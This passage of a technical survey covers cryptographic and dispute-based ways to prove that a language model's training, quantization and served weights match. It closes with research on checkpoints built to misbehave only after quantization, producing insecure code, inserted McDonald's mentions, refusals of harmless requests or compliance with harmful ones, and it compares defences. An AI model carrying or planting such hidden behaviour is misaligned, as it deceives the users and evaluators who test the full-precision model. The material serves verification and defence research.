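Ordinary training also ends with a rounding step if a developer trains with FP32 master weights and publishes a BF16 checkpoint. The published checkpoint W is then already the result of a conversion, and a proof that ended with the master weights would still have to cover that rounding.

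### What the training proofs commit to

*zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023), an early system, proves every step of training with a scaling factor of 2¹⁶. All values must lie between −32,768 and 32,768 to fit in 32-bit integers, and none overflowed in tests on an image classifier with about 10 million weights.

zkDL combines rescaling with ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The prover splits each unscaled sum into bits. The upper bits give the rescaled value, the lower bits give the remainder, and the top bit gives the sign. The circuit uses the same sign bit again in the backward pass, where ReLU blocks the gradient wherever the input was negative. Because the prover commits to these bits for every layer and step, it doesn't have to prove the steps in order. Sun and colleagues cut the proving time from 49 seconds per step to less than one by combining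 the proofs of 16 or more steps.

The committed weights come from the integer run. A GPU run from the same starting point would give different ones.

Kaizen, a 2024 system, proves gradient descent on VGG-11, an image classifier with 10.1 million weights. It also computes in a finite field, so its weights are integers too. *zkLLMPoT* quotes a proving time of 882 seconds per step for Kaizen, so 10,000 steps would take more than three months. VeriLoRA, from 2025, proves the fine-tuning of a low-rank adapter on a large language model. Its adapter weights are also integers because it commits to field elements.

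*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* also trains only an adapter. It uses 14 fractional and 14 integer bits by default, so an update has to be at least 0.00003 to change a weight. The AdamW optimizer needs even smaller numbers, because it divides each update by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, plus 10⁻⁸ to avoid division by zero. With 14 fractional bits, that constant rounds to zero, and so does the square of any gradient below about 0.0055. A working system has to store these averages at a finer scale. The paper recommends 20 fractional bits for larger models.

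The proved run produced a different model from ordinary fine-tuning, with 2.2% higher perplexity. Increasing the fractional bits from 14 to 20 reduced this difference only to 2.1%, and halving the error allowed in softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, reduced it to 2.0%. Most of the difference must therefore come from something else.

According to the paper's formula, the circuit also accepts any new value for a weight that is within a tolerance of the computed one. The tolerance is the softmax error budget, 0.003 by default, plus an allowance for fixed-point rounding. This would be far too loose, because an error of 0.003 is 1,500 times an update of 2 × 10⁻⁶, and a dishonest trainer could use it in the same direction at every step. If the circuit instead applies the tolerance to the gradient, the learning rate shrinks it. At a rate of 0.0001, plain gradient descent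 would leave a slack of only 3 × 10⁻⁷ per step. A verifier should therefore ask which version the circuit implements.

*zkLLMPoT* avoids these problems by not proving the training steps. The trainer commits to an integer copy of a finished checkpoint, an auditor then chooses test text, and the trainer proves the model's loss on that text. Of the five systems, only this one can commit to rounded weights from an ordinary GPU run. But the proof doesn't establish how the model was trained or that the integer copy matches any particular BF16 file.

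| System | What it proves | Numbers | Are the committed weights those of a GPU run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | Every training step | 32-bit integers, 16 fractional bits | No |
| Kaizen | Every training step | Integers in a field | No |
| VeriLoRA | Fine-tuning of an adapter | Integers in a field | No |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Fine-tuning of an adapter, within a tolerance | 14 fractional bits by default | No |
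| *zkLLMPoT* | The loss of a finished model | Integers with a public scaling factor | Yes, after rounding |

Two systems with the same scaling factor can still commit to different integers if they round differently. zkLLMPoT always rounds down, so with a factor of 65,536 it would encode 0.1 as 6,553, while rounding to the nearest integer gives 6,554. BF16 weights of 0.002 or more in magnitude produce the same integer either way because they are exact multiples of 1/65,536. By a rough calculation, about 5% of the weights in a typical BF16 checkpoint are not exact multiples, so their integers can depend on the rounding method.

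### Three models under one name

A company that proves both its training and its answers can have three sets of weights, and it might call any of them "the model". One is in the training proof, another in the file the server loads, and the third in the proof of the answers. The table shows what a weight of 0.1 becomes in each, leaving out the drift between training runs.

| Where the weight is | How it is stored | Value |
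|---|---|---|
| Training proof | 6,554 / 65,536 | 0.100006 |
| BF16 checkpoint | 205 / 2,048 | 0.100098 |
| Served file | 4-bit code 3, block scale 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Inference proof made from the checkpoint | 16-bit code 4,686, one scale for the whole tensor | 0.100105 |
| Inference proof made from the served file | 16-bit code 4,213, same scale | 0.090001 |

The last two rows assume that the largest weight in the tensor is 0.7. They also show that a valid inference proof can be about the wrong model, which happens if the company builds the proof from the checkpoint but serves users the 4-bit file.

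### Three ways to join them

The company can serve the proved weights exactly by storing them in FP32. FP32 can represent every integer up to 2²⁴, so with 16 fractional bits it can hold any proved weight below 256 without rounding. BF16 can't, because it has 8 significant bits and 6,554 needs 12. The FP32 file is twice the size of a BF16 one. If the weights are secret, the prover can use the random-sum check for format conversion to show that the served weights equal those from the proved training run. The server may still compute with them in floating-point, so its answers can differ slightly from those of the integer model.

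If the company wants a smaller file, it can prove a rounding step from the training proof's integers to BF16 or directly to 4-bit codes, using the constraints from the section on quantization proofs. Because the circuit starts from integers, it doesn't have to decode BF16, which would remove two of the nine lookups per weight in the earlier estimate. This proof makes the served file a fixed function of the trained weights, but the company has to serve the model from the integer run instead of the one from its GPUs.

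A company that insists on serving its GPU weights can try to prove that each one lies within some distance of its counterpart in the training proof. This is a much weaker claim, since the prover can choose any value within the bound. For a row of 4,096 weights with inputs of magnitude 1 and a bound of 0.0002, random errors within the bound typically change the row's output by about 0.007. A cheating prover who makes every error as large as allowed, and picks its sign to suit one input, can change the output by 0.82, about 110 times as much. That could be enough for a backdoor that reacts to a chosen trigger. The bound would also have to be wide enough to cover the drift between the two runs, which nobody seems to have measured for a language model.

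Rounding both models to 4 bits doesn't make them equal either. If two versions of a weight differ by a small distance d and the quantization step is s, they get different codes with a probability of about d/s. A step of 0.0054 is typical of Q4_K when the weights have a standard deviation of 0.02. With that step and a difference of 0.0001, about 2% of the codes differ, or about 130 million in a model with 7 billion weights.

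The same three methods can link the served file to the inference proof. An exact image is often practical for this link, because the company can build the proof's integers from the served file and choose a scale fine enough to represent the file's values exactly.

### Quantization for inference proofs

The reasons for choosing a number format for inference proofs differ from the reasons for choosing a 4-bit file. Yoon and colleagues ran tests on nine language models, from GPT-2 Small to the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B-A3B. They simulated the proofs' integer arithmetic on graphics processors to measure its effect on the text, and ran actual proofs on three sizes of GPT-2 using an extended version of DeepProve.

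Precision matters far more for activations, the numbers that pass between layers, than for weights. Perplexity rose by at most about 20% with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations, but it rose more than tenfold for most models with 16-bit weights and 8-bit activations. Most models needed 12- or 14-bit activations to get close to normal perplexity.

The main experiments used one fixed scale for each activation tensor, because a proof is easier when every scale is set in advance. A fixed scale has to allow for the largest activation in the calibration text, which leaves few levels for the ordinary ones. For Llama 3.1 8B with 12-bit weights and activations, perplexity on a collection of web text was 17.30 with fixed scales and 9.13 with a new scale for each token, compared with 9.12 for the BF16 model. llama.cpp also computes new activation scales for each small block as it runs, which helps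 explain why it can use 8-bit activations where a proof with fixed scales can't. Proving a new scale for every token would add range checks, and Yoon and colleagues did not measure how long these would take.

Normalization was the most damaging step in several larger models. Most current language models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the square root of its mean square. The circuit looks up the inverse square root in a table with evenly spaced inputs. In one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the mean square ranged from 0 to about 65,461, so a table with 65,536 entries had a spacing of almost 1. An input of 0.04 should give 5 and an input of 0.36 should give 1.67, but both round to the entry for zero, so the table returns the same value for both. About 66% of the inputs rounded to that entry.

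| Model | Perplexity with 16-bit tables, relative to exact functions | With 24-bit tables for RMSNorm only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.000 | not needed |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,127 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,497 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 131 | 1.001 |

In the first three affected models, the RMSNorm table caused nearly all the damage by itself. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, that table alone raised perplexity by only 4%, but removing it from the full set of tables fixed the problem, so the errors must interact. A prover who tested only GPT-2, as some earlier papers did, would not have seen this damage.

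Using fewer bits hardly changed the proving time:

| Weight bits | Activation bits | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 104 s | 222 s | 526 s |
| 8 | 16 | 103 s | 221 s | 525 s |
| 16 | 8 | 106 s | 228 s | 546 s |

A field element takes the same space whether it holds a small integer or a large one, and the circuit performs the same number of multiplications either way. This suggests that a 4-bit model would be no faster to prove than a 16-bit one, although the tests went no lower than 8 bits. Savings would come mainly from moving to a smaller field, which is possible only if all the sums fit in it.

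Shrinking two of GPT-2 Small's tables from 65,536 entries to 256 did not change the total time, because those tables accounted for little of it. Enlarging them to 16.8 million entries raised the total from 103 to 266 seconds. It therefore makes sense to use a large table for RMSNorm and small ones elsewhere.

Even in the best configuration, with 16-bit weights and activations and the larger RMSNorm tables where necessary, the integer and BF16 versions shared only 94% to 97% of their five most likely next tokens. With 12 bits, the two versions of Llama 3.1 8B shared only 61% to 65%. The simulation left some operations, such as the attention scores, in floating point, so a complete integer version may do slightly worse. A company could make a valid proof with either the 16-bit or the 12-bit version.

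In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) measured a similar gap in a system that registers a fixed-point version of a model and then proves randomly chosen parts of its computation. Their first integer version of TinyLlama-1.1B produced nonsense because the quantizer had limited the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, to 12 bits. Keeping it at about 24 bits restored sensible text. Yoon and colleagues used 24 bits from the start, which may be why they avoided this problem.

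After the repair, the registered model and its floating-point parent agreed on the most likely next token at about 85% of 334,705 positions in WikiText-2. If the disagreements were independent, about half of all four-token continuations would match. The disagreements are probably concentrated where two tokens are nearly tied, and many of the alternatives may be just as good. But a user comparing the proved text with the parent's text would often find different words.

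Lim and Yong treat this agreement as separate from the proof's validity, to be reported for each registered version. They also point out that proving the integer run doesn't show that an earlier floating-point run took place. If a server answers quickly with a GPU and proves the integer version later, the two may produce different text, and the proof covers only the integer version's. The simplest remedy is to send users the integer model's answers.

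### Models trained for a low-bit release

Some developers now train a model for the low-bit format in which they release it. OpenAI did this with MXFP4 for its gpt-oss models in August 2025, and Moonshot did it with 4-bit integers (INT4) for Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. Both use the low-bit format for the expert networks, which hold most of the weights, and more bits per weight for the rest of the model.

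The usual method is *quantization-aware training*. The program keeps high-precision master weights, rounds them to 4 bits in each forward pass, and applies the gradient to the master weights as if the rounding had not happened. The model gradually adapts to the rounding. After training, the developer publishes the rounded weights and normally keeps the master weights private.

This shortens the chain for anyone who serves the published format. The checkpoint W already contains the 4-bit codes and scales, so no third party has to choose them, and there is no importance matrix or scale search to record. Making the served file only requires copying and rearranging the codes and scales, which anyone can check bit for bit. The developer can also test the exact weights that users will run.

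It also makes the three sets of weights easier to join. In MXFP4, 32 weights share a scale that is a power of two, and each 4-bit code stands for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a sign. With a scale of 1/32, the weight 0.1 becomes 3/32, or 0.09375, which is exactly 6,144 in fixed-point with 16 fractional bits. The served file and the inference proof can hold the same number without further rounding, as long as the scale is at least 2⁻¹⁵. Nvidia's NVFP4 is slightly harder to handle because it gives every 16 weights an 8-bit floating-point scale and adds an FP32 scale for the whole tensor. A circuit can still represent the product of each code and its two scales exactly, as an integer times a power of two.

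The rounding from master weights to published weights now happens inside the developer's training program, where outsiders can't repeat it without the master weights. A proof of quantization-aware training would have to include this rounding in every forward pass, so committing to the final rounded weights would add very little work. If a developer proves only the last conversion, rounding to MXFP4 is one of the easier cases because it uses a power-of-two scale and needs no calibration data.

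Integer training also still differs from GPU training. Nvidia used NVFP4 for the matrix products throughout the pretraining of a 12-billion-parameter model, but kept the master weights in FP32. A fixed-point proof of such a run would have the same problems with vanishing updates and drift as any other.

A user who converts an MXFP4 release to Q4_K adds another step to the chain. The conversion rounds the weights a second time, to a different set of levels, so it needs the full manifest. Even plain repackaging can introduce errors, as happened when llama.cpp skipped the row reordering for NVFP4 checkpoints.

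## Proof systems that accept floating-point or approximate arithmetic

If a proof could work directly with a GPU's floating-point numbers, nobody would have to link an integer model to a BF16 one. Cryptographers have tried proving each floating-point operation, including its rounding, and proving only that a result is close to the mathematically exact one. According to *Spain*, by DeStefano, Golub and colleagues, translating programs into constraints was the step that had blocked systematic support for numerical work.

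### One addition, step by step

BF16 stores a number as an integer from 128 to 255, called the significand, times a power of two. The value nearest to 0.33 is 169 × 2⁻⁹, and the value nearest to 0.21 is 215 × 2⁻¹⁰. A processor adds them in four steps.

1. **Align.** It gives both numbers the same power of two: 338 × 2⁻¹⁰ and 215 × 2⁻¹⁰.
2. **Add.** The sum is 553 × 2⁻¹⁰.
3. **Normalize.** 553 is too large for a significand, so the processor moves to 2⁻⁸, where the significand is 138.25.
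4. **Round.** The result is 138 × 2⁻⁸, or about 0.5391 instead of 0.5400.

In a circuit, the second step needs almost no constraints. The others need many because the exponents are secret. To align the numbers, the circuit has to check which exponent is larger and turn the difference into a power of two. One method splits the difference into bits. For a difference of 5, which is 4 + 1, it multiplies 2⁴ by 2¹. To normalize, the circuit uses a range check to confirm that the new significand lies between 128 and 255. To round, the prover supplies 138 and the remainder 1, and the circuit checks that 4 × 138 + 1 = 553 and that the remainder is at most half of 4, with a rule for ties. Numbers with opposite signs need further constraints, because their leading digits can cancel and the result then shifts the other way. Zeros, infinities and error values also need separate rules.

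### Bounding the error of each operation

Garg, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Succinct Zero Knowledge for Floating Point Computations*, started this line of work for proofs that are much shorter than the computation. They don't prove the rounding. For an addition with result c, they prove only that

**|c − (a + b)| ≤ δ · |a + b|**

where δ is about the largest relative error that correct rounding can cause. The table compares the number of constraints per operation. The middle column is for the same error bound with range checks that split numbers into bits.

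| Operation | Exact rounding | Error bound, with bits | Error bound, their method |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 addition | 2,456 | 296 | 89 |
| FP32 multiplication | 8,854 | 207 | 35 |
| FP64 addition | 15,637 | 528 | 115 |
| FP64 multiplication | 44,899 | 439 | 24 |

Part of the saving comes from the exponents. In any correct addition, at least two of the three exponents (those of the inputs and the result) differ by no more than 1, so the circuit needs to compute only one arbitrary power of two. If one input is too small to affect the sum, the circuit checks that the result equals the other input.

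The rest comes from a theorem of Legendre, which implies that 4z − 3 is a sum of three squares for every positive integer z. For z = 5, it is 17 = 3² + 2² + 2². If z is zero or negative, 4z − 3 is negative and has no such sum, so the prover can use three squares to show that z is positive without splitting it into bits. Squares can wrap around in a finite field, so the prover must also show that all the numbers involved are small. The verifier tests this for the whole computation at once by asking for the sum of the numbers multiplied by small random coefficients. However, the field element for one half, which is a huge integer, passes half the time because multiplying it by an even coefficient gives a small integer. Garg and colleagues therefore guarantee only that some real numbers satisfy all the bounds, and those numbers might not be valid floating-point values.

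They calculate that proving is about 57 times faster for FP32 and 236 times faster for FP64 than with exact rounding, though the proofs are twice as long.

The bound sometimes allows more than one result. With 8-bit significands, δ is 1/256. For the exact value 138.25, the bound allows an error of 0.54, so only 138 passes. For 240.3, it allows 0.94, so both 240 and 241 pass. Garg and colleagues accept this because a prover with secret inputs can choose ones that round badly anyway. That is a good argument for claims about a result's accuracy, but a conversion claim is about its exact bits. In llama.cpp, contraction changes only the last digits of a few sums, and this is enough to change which block scale the Q4_K search selects. A prover with similar freedom in every operation could choose between nearly tied scales, so a proof of that search needs exact rounding.

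### Activation functions in double precision

*Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision* (Riasi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents ZIP, a system that proves a model's answers in FP64. ZIP uses an earlier method to prove that linear layers follow the floating-point standard. For activation functions, which are harder to prove, it uses a relative error bound. The researchers estimate that proving one value of GeLU, a common activation function, operation by operation would take 6.8 million constraints, while ZIP needs about 5,800.

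The server computes GeLU in full precision and passes the result to the next layer. The circuit has a public table of polynomials, each of which approximates GeLU on one interval. It selects the polynomial for the input's interval, evaluates it, and checks that the server's result is within a relative error δ of the polynomial's value. Extra constraints prevent a cheating prover from combining coefficients from different polynomials.

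An honest server loses no precision this way, but the guarantee against a dishonest one is weaker. ZIP sets δ to 0.0009 for ELU and SeLU, and to 0.09 for GeLU. The true value of GeLU at 1 is 0.841, so a dishonest server could use any value from about 0.77 to 0.92. Even small errors can matter. When Riasi and colleagues replaced ELU with polynomials accurate to within 0.0009 in an image model with seven activation layers, the model's average error rose by 2 to 5%.

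For conversions, FP64 can hold every BF16 weight exactly, so a prover can commit to the real checkpoint. Loosely constrained activations would be a problem in a proof of a calibration run, because an importance matrix averages squared inputs. A prover who raised an input by 9% throughout the run would raise its importance by 19%.

### A virtual machine with BF16 instructions

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a way to prove the exact BF16 and FP32 results of a GPU training run. The method would use a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs an ordinary program and produces a proof that it ran the program correctly. The machine would have dedicated BF16 and FP32 instructions so that each floating-point operation would not have to be broken into a long series of integer operations.

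Proving every operation of a large training run this way would take far too long, so the design checks samples:

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the architecture, the data and the initial weights.
2. During training, the GPUs hash six tensors per layer at every step, and separate devices hash the network traffic between machines.
3. An auditor picks a step. The developer reloads the weights from that step and runs it again to recover the intermediate tensors.
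4. The virtual machine checks these tensors against the published hashes. It then recomputes randomly chosen entries, for example one output of a matrix product from one row and one column.

The third step works only if the second run gives the same bits as the first. GPU training normally doesn't, because the order of additions varies. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed-point numbers to prove the training of decision trees, partly because floating-point training leaves no unique record to check against. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would force a fixed order instead. They report that this slows training by 1.6 to 8.2% for a 7B Llama model on eight H100 GPUs. Hashing the tensors adds 1.6 to 3.3% with a simple program, and they expect a better one to add 0.5 to 1.5%. For a model of 405 billion weights, they estimate a total overhead of about 2 to 10%, or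 $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run, not including the work of making the proofs.

They expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months and list thirteen open problems. One concerns tensor parallelism, which splits a single matrix product across several GPUs. Existing settings that make it deterministic lose 64 to 89% of the bandwidth between GPUs, so someone would have to write a new program for it. The design also doesn't cover reinforcement learning or models with several expert networks per layer, both of which are now common.

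Sampling is the weakest part of the design. If one entry in a million is wrong, an auditor needs about three million random checks for a 95% chance of finding an error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite the PCP theorem, under which a few random checks can be enough to verify a whole computation if the prover writes it in a redundant form that spreads any error widely. Plain hashes of tensors don't spread errors this way.

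If the proposal worked, it would suit conversions better than any other system here. The developer would have a commitment to the weights from the actual GPU run, and a quantizer could start from those exact weights. The same virtual machine could also run the quantizer with every rounding step fixed, so only one served file would pass. Proving the quantizer this way would probably be slow. The estimate that replaying the Q4_K search would take one to three months on one graphics card assumed a dedicated circuit, and a general-purpose machine is unlikely to be faster.

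### The ordinary sumcheck protocol

The second approach does not use exact rounding. It starts from sumcheck, which lets a verifier confirm a sum of many terms without adding them up. The terms are the values of a polynomial at all points whose coordinates are 0 or 1. For example, the terms 1, 2, 3 and 4 are the values of g(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y. Working modulo 97, the prover claims they add up to 10.

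1. The prover adds over y only and sends the result, p₁(x) = 3 + 4x. The verifier checks that p₁(0) + p₁(1) = 3 + 7 = 10. It then picks a random x, say 5, and the claim becomes p₁(5) = 23.
2. The prover sends p₂(y) = g(5, y) = 11 + y. The verifier checks that 11 + 12 = 23 and picks a random y, say 9, so the claim becomes 20.
3. The verifier computes g(5, 9) = 1 + 10 + 9 = 20 and accepts.

A prover who claims 11 has to send a false polynomial, such as 3 + 5x. At x = 5 this gives 28 instead of 23, so the prover must defend another false claim. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so in any given round a false claim leads to a true one with probability at most 1 in 97. The fields used in practice are so large that this almost never happens. A sum of a million terms takes only 20 rounds.

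### Sumcheck with a tolerance

In *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues (2025) run the sum-check protocol on real or complex numbers and let each check be off by up to a small tolerance. The tolerance is δ in the first round and halves in each later round, as does the number of terms left to sum. The prover and verifier can use any floating-point arithmetic that is precise enough.

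The tolerance creates a new way to cheat, because a round over the real numbers can make a false claim nearly true, whereas in a finite field the claim either stays false or becomes true. Suppose the verifier picks x between 0 and 1, and the prover again claims 11 and sends 3 + 5x. The error in this polynomial is x. If the verifier happens to pick 0.1, the error falls from 1 to 0.1 while the tolerance only halves, so the error is now a fifth as large relative to the tolerance. After enough lucky rounds, the error can fall within the tolerance, and the verifier accepts the false claim.

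Luck of this kind is limited because a polynomial of low degree can't be small in many places unless it is small everywhere. A straight line that reaches 1 somewhere between 0 and 1 can stay below 0.01 on at most 2% of that interval. Bitan and colleagues use inequalities of this type to bound the combined luck over all rounds. With v rounds and a polynomial of degree d in each variable, a prover whose claim is off by more than Δ passes with a probability of at most

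**vd/|S| + 2ᵛ · ((v + 1) · δ/Δ)^(1/c)**

where |S| is the number of values the verifier can pick from. The constant c is about 3d for real numbers and 2d for complex numbers whose distance from zero is 1 (the unit circle). The first term is the same as in ordinary sumcheck, and the second is the effect of the tolerance.

The second term requires high precision. Multiplying two lists of a million numbers entry by entry and summing the products takes 20 rounds with degree 2. For complex numbers, reducing the second term to 1/4 requires a δ of about 2⁻⁹² times Δ. The rounding errors must be about two million times smaller than δ, so the arithmetic needs roughly 113 bits of precision, while FP64 has 53. A better choice of one parameter in the analysis reduces the number of bits needed, and software can provide the extra precision, but an ordinary GPU run is far too imprecise.

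Publishing such a proof for anyone to check is harder. The usual technique, the Fiat–Shamir transformation, replaces the verifier's random choices with hashes of the prover's messages, so a cheating prover can retry each round in private until the hash gives a helpful value. In the same example, keeping the chance of successful cheating per try below 2⁻¹⁰⁰ would require δ to be about 2⁻⁴⁰⁴⁰ times Δ. Bitan and colleagues describe a cheating strategy that nearly achieves their bound, so a better analysis can't improve the bound much. They conjecture that running many copies of the protocol in parallel would solve the problem without more precision.

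### From one sum to a layered circuit

A neural network is a long chain of sums and products, so its proof needs more than one sumcheck. The standard extension, a 2008 protocol by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, arranges the computation in layers. It uses sumcheck to turn a claim about each layer into a claim about the layer before it, until the remaining claim is about the input, which the verifier can check directly. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a version in which the prover and verifier both compute approximately.

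The protocol has two error thresholds, Δ₀ and Δ. If the claimed output is within Δ₀ of the exact one, the verifier always accepts an honest prover. If it is off by more than Δ, the verifier rejects any prover with high probability. The protocol guarantees neither outcome for errors between the two thresholds.

An error could shrink a little in every layer, so Das and colleagues set the tolerances starting from the input, where the verifier's only error is its own rounding, and work back to the output. Each tolerance is large enough that an error above it will very probably still exceed the tolerance at the next check. Each layer also leaves the verifier with two claims about the layer before, each at a different point. The original protocol merges them at a random point on the line between those two points, but this point usually lies off the unit circle, where the error bounds no longer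 hold. Das and colleagues instead add the two claims using a random coefficient from the unit circle, and leave the points unchanged.

The number of extra bits these proof systems need grows roughly in proportion to the depth of the circuit. This is reasonable for a single pass through a model, but a training run of 10,000 steps is about 10,000 times as deep as one step. The developer could prove each step separately, but each proof would add a new error allowance.

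Neither paper reports an implementation, and there are three obstacles to using the protocol for conversions. First, it compares the output with the exact result, not with what a GPU computed. Rounding to BF16 can change a number by 1 part in 256, so a GPU's result would normally lie far outside Δ₀. A prover could recompute one pass in high precision and show that the GPU's answer was close, but over a whole training run the two computations diverge. Second, in the zero-knowledge version, the amount of data the parties exchange grows with the size of the secret input. If the weights are secret, the proof would be at least comparable in size to the model. Third, the circuits can only add and multiply, so rounding a weight to a code needs a separate, exact proof.

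### When two codes are both acceptable

An approximate value is also not enough for the rounding step, because a small error can change the result. If an approximate proof shows that a weight is 0.2500 ± 0.0001 and the block scale is 0.1, the scaled weight lies between 2.499 and 2.501 and could round to either 2 or 3.

| Weight | Weight divided by scale | Code | Served weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2499 | 2.499 | 2 | 0.2 |
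| 0.2500 | 2.5 | 2 or 3, depending on the tie rule | 0.2 or 0.3 |
| 0.2501 | 2.501 | 3 | 0.3 |

Both served weights are consistent with the proof, although they differ by 0.1, a thousand times the stated uncertainty of 0.0001. At least two served files are therefore consistent with the proof, and each additional weight this close to a rounding tie doubles that number.

With a scale of 0.1, about 0.2% of weights are within 0.0001 of a tie. With the Q4_K step of 0.0054, about 3.7% are, or 260 million weights in a 7B model. The prover could choose the codes for these weights together to suit one particular input, as it could with the small errors that a distance bound allows.

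A smaller tolerance removes only some of the ambiguity. At a tolerance of about 4 × 10⁻¹³, we would expect fewer than one weight in a 7B model to fall near a tie by chance. But about 20 million BF16 weights in such a model fall exactly on a tie under the simple rule, and any tolerance above zero leaves their rounding ambiguous.

The prover could first commit to one particular BF16 checkpoint within the tolerance, then quantize it with an exact proof. Only one served file would then match the commitment. But the prover could still choose which checkpoint to commit to, because the tolerance can include more than one BF16 value for a weight. Near 0.02, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a tolerance of 0.0001 leaves a choice of two values for almost two thirds of the weights. An approximate proof of training followed by an exact proof of quantization therefore ties the served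 file to one checkpoint, but the training proof would have accepted a huge number of others.

### Settling disputes with tolerances

When the weights are public, people can check an approximate result without a cryptographic proof. Yao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *TAO*, describe a system in which a provider's answer stands unless someone challenges it. The model's owner first publishes hashes of the weights and of the list of operations, along with a tolerance for each operation, such as one matrix product. A challenger who reruns the model and gets a result outside the tolerance opens a dispute:

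1. The provider divides the computation into parts and commits to the inputs and outputs of each.
2. The challenger points to the first part whose output is outside the tolerance.
3. They repeat this until only one operation is left. With 1,000 operations and ten parts per round, this takes three rounds.
4. A referee checks that operation, using either a worst-case bound from the floating-point standard or a vote by a small committee that applies measured tolerances.

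Worst-case bounds assume that all rounding errors point in the same direction, whereas real ones mostly cancel out. Yao and colleagues measured rounding differences between four types of GPU and found them 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the worst-case bounds for language models. They then attacked the system with changes designed to stay within the tolerances. Up to 2.4% of the attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded with worst-case bounds alone, but none did with the measured tolerances, even when they tripled them, and no honest result failed. Running the model this way added about 0.3% to the response time.

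The system relies on someone with enough computing power to rerun the model and on a committee with an honest majority. The checkers also need access to the weights, so the system is an alternative to public recomputation, not to a zero-knowledge proof.

For conversions, a dispute system would be most useful where exact recomputation fails. Liu and Tsai could not reproduce bartowski's importance matrix bit for bit, but their version typically differed by only about 1 part in 18,000. A dispute system could confirm that such a matrix came from the stated calibration text, up to normal rounding differences. It should not apply the same tolerance to the codes. One changed code moves a weight by a full quantization step, which would look like cheating even if the weight had simply fallen almost halfway between two codes. A tolerance wide enough to allow that change would also allow deliberate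 edits, so others should still recompute the codes bit for bit from the published matrix.

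## What a faithful conversion does not show about behaviour

A proof of conversion establishes which numbers are in Q. A test result describes how one set of weights behaves, so a test of W doesn't describe Q, which has different weights. With a scale of 0.1, the weights 0.26 and 0.34 both get the code 3, so a huge number of checkpoints round to the same Q. Suppose one of them passes a safety test and another fails it. A valid proof can link Q to either one, but Q can't behave like both, so the proof doesn't show whether Q would pass.

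Q usually behaves much like W, because the rounding errors are small and largely cancel out. The exceptions are checkpoints that someone has designed to behave differently once rounded, and ordinary checkpoints where the errors happen to change something nobody tested.

### Harm that appears only after quantization

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, were the first to prepare language models that behave normally at full precision and misbehave after an honest user quantizes them. They targeted three formats that set each block's scale from its largest weight. At full precision, their version of StarCoder-3B, a programming model, wrote secure code in 82.6% of test cases, more than the original's 70.5%. After 8-bit rounding, it did so in 2.8%.

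llama.cpp's K formats looked harder to exploit because their scales come from a search. Egashira and colleagues showed in 2025 that this doesn't protect them. They tested three models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights and nine K formats. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B, with one prepared checkpoint per harm that targeted all nine formats at once.

| Measure | Full precision | Q4_K_M | Most affected format | Largest gap |
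|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code without known vulnerabilities | 100.0% | 36.1% | 11.3% (Q3_K_S) | 88.7 points |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.9% | 77.1% | 85.9% (Q5_K_S) | 85.0 points |
| Harmless requests refused | 1.6% | 23.4% | 31.7% (Q3_K_L) | 30.1 points |

The Q4_K_M versions scored within a point of the full-precision ones on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, so a routine quality check would not have revealed the problem. In a separate test on four chat models with 1 to 3 billion weights, harmful requests succeeded at most 15% of the time at full precision and 75 to 94% in Q4_K_M.

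The same method worked only partly on GPTQ. For a 1.5B model, it opened a gap of 53 points in code security but less than one point in mentions of McDonald's. That partial resistance now offers little reassurance, because *Widening the Gap* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026) reports high success rates against GPTQ, AWQ and llama.cpp's I-quants, the family that includes IQ4_XS. *AGENTQ* (2026) extends the threat to agents, models that act by calling software tools.

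The quantizer works correctly in all of these cases, so a rebuild, an attestation or a zero-knowledge proof would each confirm that the file was converted correctly. Liu and Tsai list what re-derivation offers a verifier against each kind of threat, and their entry for a malicious W begins with "Nothing".

### Defences change the file

One defence is to add a little random noise to the weights before rounding them. In the 2024 study, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 raised the share of secure code generated by an 8-bit version of Phi-2 from 18.5% to 97.5%, with no loss in coding ability. Noise of 0.0001 raised the share only to 32.6%, while noise of 0.01 cut the model's score on a coding test from 43.6% to 13.8%. The right amount also varies by model. In the 2025 study, it was 0.001 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.0001 for Llama 3.1 8B. A user who doesn't know whether anyone has tampered with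 a model has trouble choosing the amount, because there is no visible attack to test it against.

Seo, Park and Park (2026), in *ReQOR*, compared noise with several newer defences. Against three older attacks, noise of 0.001 usually worked, and so did QuantGuard, which changes the direction in which weights round. QVec, which shifts the weights to counteract the change that quantization causes, also stopped most attacks but lowered MMLU by 5 to 11 points. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026), which introduced QVec, had reported that it preserved such scores, though not in the same experiments. The attack by Zhan and colleagues defeated all three defences:

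| Defence | Attack success | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 63.4% |
| Noise of 0.001 | 58.7% | 62.0% |
| QVec | 65.6% | 62.3% |
| QuantGuard | 69.4% | 63.3% |
| ReQOR, small adapter | 6.9% | 63.6% |
| ReQOR, full adapter | 0.3% | 64.0% |

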